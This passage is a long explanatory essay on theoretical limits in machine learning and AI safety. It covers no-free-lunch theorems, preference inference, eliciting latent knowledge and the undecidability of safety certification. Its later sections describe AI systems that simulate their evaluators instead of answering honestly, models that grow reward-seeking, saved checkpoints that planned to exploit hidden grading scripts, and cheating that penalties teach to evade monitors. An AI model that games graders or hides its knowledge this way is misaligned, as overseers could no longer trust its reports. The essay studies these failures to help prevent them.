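In the optimisation version, an algorithm chooses which input to try next on the basis of the values it has found so far. Someone who wants a safe berry can taste them in any order, and may let the first result decide which berry she tastes second. Over the eight targets, she finds a safe berry at the first attempt in four cases, at the second in two, at the third in one, and never in one, whatever her method. In general, for any two algorithms *a* and *b* and any sequence of values *v* found in *m* attempts,

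Σ P(*v* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*v* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible target *f*. So when the aim is to find a maximum, an algorithm that always steps downhill does as well on average as one that always steps uphill. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct attempts and ignore running time.

### Unequal weights

Both results depend on how we weight the targets. Suppose berries often come from the same kind of bush, so that "all safe" and "all poisonous" each have probability 1/4 and the six mixed targets each have 1/12. The learner who expects white to match blue is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12, or two thirds, and the learner who expects the opposite is right with probability one third.

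However, these weights do not help the person searching for a safe berry. Swapping the berries leaves the weights unchanged, so no order of tasting is better than another. The optimisation theorem holds whenever shuffling the inputs leaves the weights unchanged, which is a weaker condition than equal weights.

Giving every target equal weight amounts to assuming that labels are independent coin tosses, so the labels of the red and blue berries carry no information about the label of the white one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make this a central criticism of the claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent. The claim holds in a world where learning is impossible, but nobody has given a reason to think we live in such a world.

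Wolpert never said that it was. In the 1996 paper he denied that algorithms are equivalent in practice, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he describes the equal weighting as a tool for comparing them. He puts more emphasis on a formula that holds for any weights, in which an algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all targets, of its performance on each target multiplied by that target's probability. The two-thirds figure above is an example. An algorithm does well to the extent that its strengths match the targets that actually occur.

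Wolpert also argues that a practitioner has to know what structure a problem has, not just that it has some, and build that structure into the algorithm. If we know only that the eight berry targets have unequal probabilities, those probabilities might favour either learner. To support this, he proves that search algorithms also tie when we average over all possible ways of weighting the targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this proof repeats the assumption one level up by treating all weightings alike. Their reply defeats the claim of equivalence but not the practical advice, because a learner still needs some reason to expect one pattern rather than its opposite.

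### Guarantees relative to a model

The theorem is hardest to believe when applied to cross-validation, in which a researcher trains several algorithms on part of her data, tests them on the rest and keeps the best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Averaged over all targets, the two methods perform equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce targets on which anti-cross-validation does better, and that no scientist would use it. He concludes that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

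Sterkenburg and Grünwald think learning theory already explains the preference. Many standard algorithms take data and a model from the user, where a model is a set of candidate rules. The simplest picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. If the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the later cases, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *N*/(2*n*)), where *N* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of examples. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors has an expected error rate within the same margin of the worst candidate's.

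This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If the model contains every possible target on *m* inputs, it contains 2^*m* targets. As long as the examples don't outnumber the inputs, the formula then gives at least 59 percentage points, which is worse than a coin flip, so the bound is vacuous. It becomes informative only if the model leaves out nearly all targets, which is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the hypotheses that fit the data over others. If labels were random, the guarantee would still hold, but the best candidate in a small model would be hardly better than a coin flip.

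Wolpert objects that such guarantees fix the target and average over the training sets a researcher might have drawn, whereas she has one training set and doesn't know the target. A guarantee about the target, given her training set, would require weights on the possible targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that the user must justify her choice of model, and that the justification may lead back to Hume's problem of induction. The guarantees also no longer hold under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

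They propose a weaker no-free-lunch statement that needs no weights. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. The order of "for every" and "there is" matters again, because the situation may be different for each learner. They cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the two orders. Every prediction requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all predictions require the same one.

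### Simple patterns in data and in networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data and neural networks are both biased towards simple patterns, so the assumption modern machine learning makes fits the world. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Random strings are almost never simple, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

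To test how compressible real labels are, they used trained networks as compressors. If a network predicts the labels well, you can store the network and a list of corrections instead of the labels. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two datasets of small photographs, the network and corrections together took up much less space than the labels. They also proved that if labels are random, with high probability no classifier does appreciably better than chance unless its description is about as long as the data.

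In another experiment, researchers gave tables of data, such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, to a network designed for pictures, treating each column as one pixel. The network did well even though neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, which should have made its design a handicap. A guaranteed upper limit on its error, based only on the simplicity of what it had learned, came close to its measured error.

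The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. For instance, 0, 3, 8, 15 comes from a short one, (2 + *i*) × *i*. This alone is weak evidence about networks in general, because GPT-3 had learned from human text, which contains many sequences with short formulas. Better evidence comes from untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random weights, which also produced repetitive strings of ten symbols far more often than irregular ones.

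Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias. They are right that the theorems don't show that each problem needs its own specialised algorithm. They combined a small network that does better on small data sets with a large one that does better on large data sets, added a penalty that favoured the small one, and got good results on data sets of both sizes. But this supports a particular assumption, and the theorems show only that a learner needs some assumption. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), that a free lunch exists if simpler targets have higher probability. Wolpert answered that they had chosen how to weight the targets, which is consistent with his theorem.

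Later work casts doubt on whether the assumption is a general law of reasoning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the simplicity bias of deep learning "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good", and notes that this assumption includes a choice of language for measuring simplicity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the bias of standard networks hurts performance, and improves results by changing the function that each artificial neuron computes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that different kinds of image task need to be considered separately. Researchers also disagree about the origin of the bias. Many attributed it to gradient descent, the usual training method, but *Neural Redshift* (2024) lists evidence against this, including networks that generalise well after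 training without gradients.

None of this shows whether a given trained model has inputs on which it fails. The theorems compare learners across problems, and Goldblum and colleagues warn against confusing a problem that a learner cannot master with an unusual input that it gets wrong on a problem it has mastered. A bias towards simplicity may even hide a failure, because the toy model with one secret string behaves exactly like a simple, harmless one on any training set that lacks the string.

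### Inferring what someone wants

One more observation would settle the berry example, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a problem where further observation doesn't help. A program watches a person and tries to work out her reward function, which scores how much she values each action in each situation. If it succeeds, it can help her get what she wants, perhaps better than she could herself. Since people make mistakes, the program must also work out her planner, the procedure, with all its biases, that turns her reward function into behaviour.

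Suppose Ada has tea instead of coffee every morning. At least three readings fit.

| Reading | Ada's reward function | Ada's planner | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Tea scores 1, coffee 0 | Picks the highest score | Bring tea |
| Anti-rational | Tea scores −1, coffee 0 | Picks the lowest score | Bring coffee |
| Indifferent | Everything scores 0 | Picks tea whatever the scores | Nothing helps or harms |

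All three explanations predict that Ada will drink tea tomorrow. The general theorem says that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what Ada would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer adds nothing. Saying that she likes tea is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Ada might say it because it brings her more of what she dislikes.

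Preferring simple explanations helps in ordinary learning, so one would expect it to help here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

1. Anyone who has a reading that fits can compute Ada's behaviour from it, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no reading that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
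2. Anyone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into each of the three readings with a few extra lines of code. For the rational one, score 1 for whatever Ada would do and 0 for everything else, and let the planner pick the highest score.
3. So all three readings are within a small constant of the simplest possible.
4. Given any reading, including the true one, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. The result fits equally well and is about as simple.

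The last step is the most damaging because it makes Ada's preferences and their exact opposite almost equally complex. The researchers also argue that the reading most people would accept is more complex than the three in the table. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price she will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and the reversal argument does not depend on it.

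The result does need a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct reading has a one-character program. The correct reading would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had put the answer in. "About as simple" also allows large differences in probability. The usual simplicity weighting halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of ten bits makes one reading about a thousand times likelier than another. Simplicity might therefore strongly favour one reading for reasons that have more to do with notation than with Ada. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

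A helper that misreads a person's preferences can serve that person very badly. A theorem about corrupted rewards implies that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret, the shortfall from the best it could have done, is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that this reward function is plausible for the person being helped.

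### Adding an assumption

If we assume only that Ada does better than chance at getting what she wants, we can rule out both the anti-rational and the indifferent readings of the tea example. Programs that infer rewards usually assume something close to this, called noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often and make random mistakes. But many human mistakes are not random. Under this assumption, someone who puts off a dull task every day would seem to want it left undone. Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, and inferred those along with the rewards.

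Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. Their theorem implies that people who agree in this way must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Agreement does not make those assumptions correct, and people do not always agree. The paper cites studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational.

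Inspecting how someone decides may also help. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice holds a strong hand and calls. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are opposites but lead to the same call. If we could read her algorithm, we might see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. The theorem assumes black-box access, so white-box access avoids its conclusion, provided that the internal variables mean what they seem to mean. Nobody can read such variables so easily in a human brain.

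Present language models probably absorb many of the missing assumptions from text. When people write to a railway company to complain that they ran for a train and missed it, they take it as understood that they wanted to catch it, and a model that learns to continue such letters will learn the same reading. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because treating what people write as broadly true, rather than as more behaviour to explain, is itself a normative assumption. That assumption may be good for ordinary cases, but it is weakest where people disagree or have never had to judge. A model that can give the usual reading also may not act on it or report its own view honestly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) faces the same difficulty, because it is also a problem of underdetermination.

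So Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption is needed, which is a much weaker result than that no assumption is good enough. They see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will determine the rest. How minimal these can be is an open and partly practical question. A weak assumption settles the tea example but not whether a smoker wants to quit. A strong one settles both, but if it is wrong, the helper may do serious harm while confident that it is helping.

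## Whether training can guarantee honest answers

Suppose an AI system predicts what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions, and people then carry out whichever series it predicts will produce the best-looking pictures. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. A system good enough to predict the pictures probably represents the tampering somewhere inside, but the pictures do not reveal it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how people could train such a system to report what it knows, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The knowledge is latent in that the people asking cannot see the answer for themselves.

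The obvious way to train a system to answer honestly is to ask it questions that people can check, reward the right answers, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully when nobody can check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove several theorems about when this method can fail. The theorems are weaker than the title suggests, but they help identify what a developer would have to add to the method.

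### Observable and latent variables

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the AI's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a circle shows what influences that fact, and an arrow into a square shows what the AI can see when it makes that decision.

The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, arrows run from these three observable variables to the AI's answer. Sunshine affects the measurements but is latent, meaning nobody measured it, so no arrow runs directly from sunshine to the answer or the reward. The AI and its developers can both guess at the sunshine from the temperature, but the developers can only mark the AI's answer against their own guess.

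People and AI can also learn different things from the same data. A drone might stream its laser range readings to an operator who cannot interpret them, while the drone's software works out the size and distance of every object nearby.

A distribution shift is a change in how some of the facts in the diagram behave. For example, the wind gauge might jam and always show no wind. Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such shift. If a robustly capable AI learns of the jam, and its answers about wind are marked against another station's readings, it ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the rest of the report. Robust capability is an idealisation, because no existing system is optimal under every shift.

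### Truthful answers and honest ones

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest, by the paper's definition, if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world. Suppose a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time, and this time the linesman is wrong. The referee's call is honest but not truthful. The same is true if a referee overrules a correct flag because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes.

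Developers cannot directly reward honesty, because they cannot see what the AI believes. But they can reward true answers where they can check them, which often works just as well. If a league pays a referee for every call that an infallible video review confirms, his best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely.

Theorem 4.1 shows that, in suitable environments, if the AI's observations settle the answer to a question, there is a level of capability above which its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that if an agent's reward falls short of the optimum by less than δ under every shift, the probabilities in its model of the world must be within some fixed multiple of δ of the true ones. When the observations settle the answer, the true probability of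 that answer is 1. If δ is small enough, the agent must therefore give that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

The condition about observations is demanding, since the weather report would have to leave no doubt about the sunshine. It also covers only the information available and ignores the computation needed to draw conclusions from it. For example, a program's text may determine whether the program is correct, yet checking this can take more computation than anyone has. Friedl and colleagues exclude this difficulty by assuming that every agent makes the best possible use of its model.

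### The engineer and her simulator

The paper's main example is an AI that labels code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels the training examples, and all her labels are right because the training set contains only code she can judge. Later the AI has to label code with a bug too subtle for her to notice.

Two policies get full marks in training. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other predicts what the engineer would say about it. They agree on every piece of code in the training set but disagree about the code with the subtle bug, which the engineer would approve. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator. Christiano and colleagues had called it a human simulator, but the evaluator could also be a set of automatic tests or another AI.

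An evaluation simulator may understand the subtle bug perfectly well. It fails through what the paper calls goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there. Lemma 1 shows that training may produce such an agent if three conditions hold: two goals recommend the same behaviour throughout training, pursuing one of them elsewhere would have very bad results by the standard of the other, and training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere. Because the two goals agree in training, this agent is also optimal for the right goal there, so training may produce it.

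In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the different readings of Ada's taste for tea all predicted the same behavior for the rest of her life. The two code checkers give different answers to some questions, so further evidence could in principle distinguish them, but nobody can grade those answers as right or wrong.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

Theorem 5.1 shows that if the engineer makes learnable mistakes in her training labels, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable when, given what the AI can see, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. Training rewards the agent for matching her verdict, so an optimal agent gives her most likely verdict.

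Some made-up figures show which mistakes matter. The reward is 1 for matching the engineer and 0 otherwise, and she never rejects sound code.

| What the AI can tell about the code | Share of such faults the engineer catches | Expected reward for "faulty" | Expected reward for "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It certainly has a fault | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| It certainly has a fault, of a kind she usually misses | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
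| It has a fault with probability 55% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The honest answer is "faulty" in all three rows, but it earns the highest expected reward only in the first. The engineer's occasional mistakes do no harm when the AI is certain of the answer. When it is unsure, even an engineer who catches four faults in five can give the dishonest answer a higher expected reward.

Unlike Lemma 1, Theorem 5.1 has no "may" in its conclusion, but it applies only to optimal agents. An honest AI loses 0.6 of a point on each piece of code of the kind in the second row. If one piece in 10,000 is of that kind, the average loss is 0.00006 of a point per piece. Training that stops a little short of the optimum could easily leave an AI honest despite such a small loss. The pressure towards dishonesty is much greater if the engineer's blind spots come up often.

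The paper's definition of "dishonest" also covers a wide range of agents, since one dishonest answer is enough to make an agent dishonest. An agent that is optimal in training must repeat the engineer's learnable mistakes there, but the theorem does not show how it behaves elsewhere. An agent that is optimal under every shift, and still aims to match her verdicts, repeats her mistakes everywhere, including on subjects she understands far less well than code.

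### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If training does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof shows that simulating the evaluator and telling the truth score equally well in training but differently elsewhere, then applies Lemma 1.

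Friedl and colleagues call training "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The theorem assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and concludes that it may produce a particular one, the evaluation simulator. Most of this conclusion is already in the premise. The proof adds that an evaluation simulator is optimal in training even when every piece of feedback is correct, which is useful to know because one might expect perfect feedback to exclude it.

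The word "may" doesn't imply any particular probability either. If a method produced an honest AI 999,999 times in a million, it would still be true that the method may produce a simulator. The theorem also doesn't show how often a simulator would mislead anyone in use, because that depends on how many of the questions the evaluator would get wrong.

The paper's conclusion includes the indifference condition, but its abstract omits it and states that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Without that condition the claim is false under the paper's own definitions, which allow a training algorithm to be any rule that turns a starting agent and a set of data into a finished agent. One such rule picks an honest agent from all those that fit the feedback. Nobody knows how to write that rule down or recognise it, so its existence doesn't help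 developers. But it means the obstacle is a lack of knowledge about training, which research might reduce.

Adding harder questions to the training set can help developers avoid Theorem 5.2 only if someone can grade the answers correctly. If the engineer gets those questions predictably wrong, Theorem 5.1 applies instead, and simulation goes from being a possible outcome to being the policy that earns the highest reward.

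Economists and forecasters have long used payment schemes that make honest reports the most profitable, but someone has to pay out each time. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires an AI that stays honest even when no reward depends on its answers, so training has to shape the AI's goals.

### Limits of the formal model

Friedl and colleagues limit their model to questions about the value of a variable, which excludes questions about causes. They assume that the developers and the AI use the same variables and language. But a very advanced AI might divide up the world so differently that some human questions have no clear honest answer, a problem they leave to later work. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. They do not offer a solution to ELK.

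Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also inherit conditions from Richens and Everitt's theorem. The theorems hold for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best policy depends on the facts and the decision does not influence anything else that affects the reward. Much real training breaks the last condition, because human raters usually read an answer before they judge it, and the answer can sway their verdict. If it does, an optimal AI would give whichever answer is most convincing, which may be neither true nor what the raters would have thought on their own.

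### Which agents training favours

Real training is unlikely to treat all optimal agents alike. Neural networks have a bias towards simple patterns, but it is hard to say which policy this favours. A simulator needs to understand the engineer as well as the code, so an honest code checker may be simpler. But a model trained on human writing already has a good deal of information about people, and translating its own concepts into human terms may be more complex than imitating a person.

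Selection by reward is easier to analyse. In its simplest form, the Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in a trait's average level as the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, reward takes the place of reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of the equation on small language models. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and a separate trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have been correlated with high reward.

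Under perfect feedback, honesty and simulation earn the same reward, so their covariance with reward is zero and selection favors neither. If a model starts out honest in nine attempts out of ten, reward alone gives no reason to expect that share to change. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, which developers can influence. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, simulation earns more reward and should become more common.

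The variety of training tasks may also matter. The blog post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which a policy of working out what the grader rewards competes with habits that earn reward without reasoning about it. A habit that works on one kind of task is reinforced only on that task, whereas studying the grader is reinforced on every task. In the toy model, enough variety lets studying the grader prevail even if it starts out very rare. Multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold cut in its starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments.

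These arguments compare an agent that simulates the grader with one that relies on narrow habits. They do not show that the simulator does better than an honest agent, because telling the truth is also rewarded wherever the feedback is correct. Varied training environments favour the simulator over the honest agent only if the feedback in some of them contains mistakes that the simulator can exploit.

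*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test how reward-seeking a model is after a real training run, meaning the extent to which its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Observing its behaviour does not reveal this if the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

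The models were saved states from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Its sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, where the late model more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or the company's leadership.

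The researchers had to set two authorities against each other because, in early trials that described only one, models guessed that the others would agree with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law on coding style and concluded that the leadership must endorse it. In a check on short programming tasks, the two-sided method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

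So this training run was not neutral, at least on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about Theorem 5.2, because nobody has shown that the run's graders were free of mistakes. Some of the saved models openly planned to exploit hidden grading scripts, which suggests the graders did make mistakes. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Both results fit the mechanism behind Theorem 5.1, in which a model gains reward by studying an exploitable grader. Neither experiment measured whether a model reports hidden facts truthfully, which is what ELK requires.

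vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment as a course project on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small project on another model does not overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says training is far from certain to produce reward-seeking or related motivations. It mentions one countermeasure, inoculation prompting, in which the developer's instructions during training ask for the behaviour that the grader will reward. A model that follows instructions then gets as much reward as one that tries to work out what the grader rewards.

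### Feedback from inside the model

Theorem 5.2 is about training that uses only the AI's answers. With white-box access, developers can also use the AI's internals, which might differ between the honest agent and the simulator even when their answers are the same.

A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the right answer from the activations. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy that the models' answers lost when "Bob" was present, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The second figure is more relevant to ELK, which concerns questions whose answers people cannot check.

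Companies have begun to use such tools on their strongest models. Højmark and colleagues summarise two cases that Anthropic reported in 2026. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes found that internal patterns differed depending on how easy a task was to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. This intervention is more informative than the probes alone because it shows that the model was using the representation.

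Probes still face a version of the original problem. People usually train a probe on questions whose answers they know. A simulator's activations may contain both whether the code is correct and what the engineer will say about it, and because the two coincide on those questions, the probe could learn to detect either. Probes are far simpler than the models they are applied to, which leaves fewer possibilities, but learning the right one still depends on an inductive bias. The researchers who built the quirky models could see when a probe was wrong because they knew the truth throughout, which developers who need ELK often will not.

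### Better evaluators, and other uses for poor ones

The theorems don't rule out improving the evaluator. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from its predicted position. Similarly, a crash can reveal a bug that every reviewer missed. If an evaluator made no mistakes under any shift, simulating her would be the same as telling the truth, and the premise of Theorem 5.2 would fail. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

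*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with information about how good each one is, and then asking it in use for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will learn how verdicts change as evaluators improve and extrapolate to the ideal. But people have no ideal evaluator to train with, so the training data are equally consistent with a model that extrapolates to the truth and one that extrapolates to the judgment of a very clever person who still misses some things.

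Another approach keeps the poor evaluator, here a monitor that looks for cheating during training, but doesn't penalise the model for what it detects. Such penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) direct whatever a model learns from a detected cheat into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this could also remove kinds of cheating the monitor couldn't detect, presumably because the detected and undetected cheats relied on some of the same parameters. The method avoids the incentive behind Theorem 5.1, because matching the monitor's mistakes no longer earns a higher reward, but it depends on the network storing related kinds of cheating together.

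How much of the problem remains depends on why people want the AI's answers. A company that uses the code checker to save time, on programs its engineers could test thoroughly themselves, faces little risk from an evaluation simulator. If the company bought the checker because its engineers can no longer follow the programs, the simulator will make its errors on the very code the company needs help with.

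## Undecidability and worst-case hardness

An evaluation simulator escapes notice because developers judge it by its answers. Some of the oldest theorems in computer science limit even a checker that has the program's full code and unlimited time. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. Other questions are decidable, but every known method takes impractically long on the hardest cases. Writers on AI safety have used both kinds of result to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as safe. But the results concern a checker that must handle every program, whereas a developer needs to certify only one and can choose which one to build. Developers have used that freedom to build some provably reliable software, but it helps much less with large neural networks.

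### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program H takes any program's code and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program would halt on that input. We can then write a program D that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If H reports "halts", D runs forever, and if H reports "runs forever", D halts. When D is run on its own code, whatever H reports about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

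In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof turns a checker for such a property into a checker for halting.

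1. Consider a program that runs forever and outputs nothing. Assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose a program Q that has the property.
3. To find out whether some program T halts, write a new program that runs T, discards its output, and then behaves exactly like Q.
4. If T halts, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. If T never halts, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property.
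5. A perfect checker for the property would therefore reveal whether T halts.

No algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program ever sends an email, because that is a semantic property. A text search can decide whether the code contains an instruction for sending email, since that is a property of the code itself. Rejecting every program that contains the instruction also rejects some harmless ones, such as a program that never reaches it. Many practical tools work this way despite the false alarms.

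### What the AI versions rule out

The harm theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues is in effect a case of Rice's theorem, because "harms humans" is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. To get from all programs to one superintelligent machine, they also assume that the machine can run any program, that its input may describe any program, and that it has an operation that harms humans. It follows that no algorithm can sort the machine's possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones.

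This does concern a single machine, but one that will run any program it receives, including a one-line program that orders harm. Such a machine is obviously dangerous, even without a theorem. A machine with no harmful operation, or one that runs only a restricted class of programs, does not meet the assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that any superintelligence worth having would meet it. They grant that people are right to trust billions of ordinary programs for practical purposes without proofs of safety, but say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a machine that keeps adapting.

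Pérez-Acle distinguishes between confirming that a program breaks a rule and confirming that it keeps one. If the rule is never to open the safe, a gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no procedure eventually confirms every safe program without also confirming an unsafe one, because no finite record of behaviour shows that something will never happen. For two other rules, he proves that no procedure can confirm all the violations and none can confirm all the compliant programs. One requires a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secret memos it reads, and the other requires every request to get an answer eventually.

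He also works out which rules about visible behaviour are easier to certify. For every program that follows such a rule, some finite record of its behaviour must be enough to prove that it complies, whatever it does next. He therefore advises rule-writers to require a visible event, such as publishing a signed statement before acting.

A list of safe programs is sound if it includes no unsafe program. Any sound list misses a safe program only slightly longer than the code that checks the list. The missed program searches for evidence that would put it on the list and, if it finds any, does something unsafe by opening the safe. A sound list cannot include it, so it searches harmlessly forever. The gatekeeper loses nothing by leaving this program out, since it does no useful work. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and his sound methods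 settled the safety of 98.2 per cent of them and were never wrong. He points out that working systems already accept incomplete lists. For example, eBPF is a way of adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, and its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once when alignment means correct behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable verifier has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which applies to systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not such systems in the strict sense, because they have fixed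 context windows and finite precision, so for them the argument relies on a hardness result instead.

The other part of the argument is that a verifier with limited time can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. This is true of black-box tests, but Agarwal states the theorem for all sound and tractable verifiers. The paper's running example shows that this is too broad. Each model in it is a single number θ between 0 and 1. The model outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier with white-box access can read θ. Even with black-box access, one query at exactly 0.05 classifies every model correctly except the one with θ = 0.05. For real networks, it may well be unclear which inputs to test, but that needs a separate argument.

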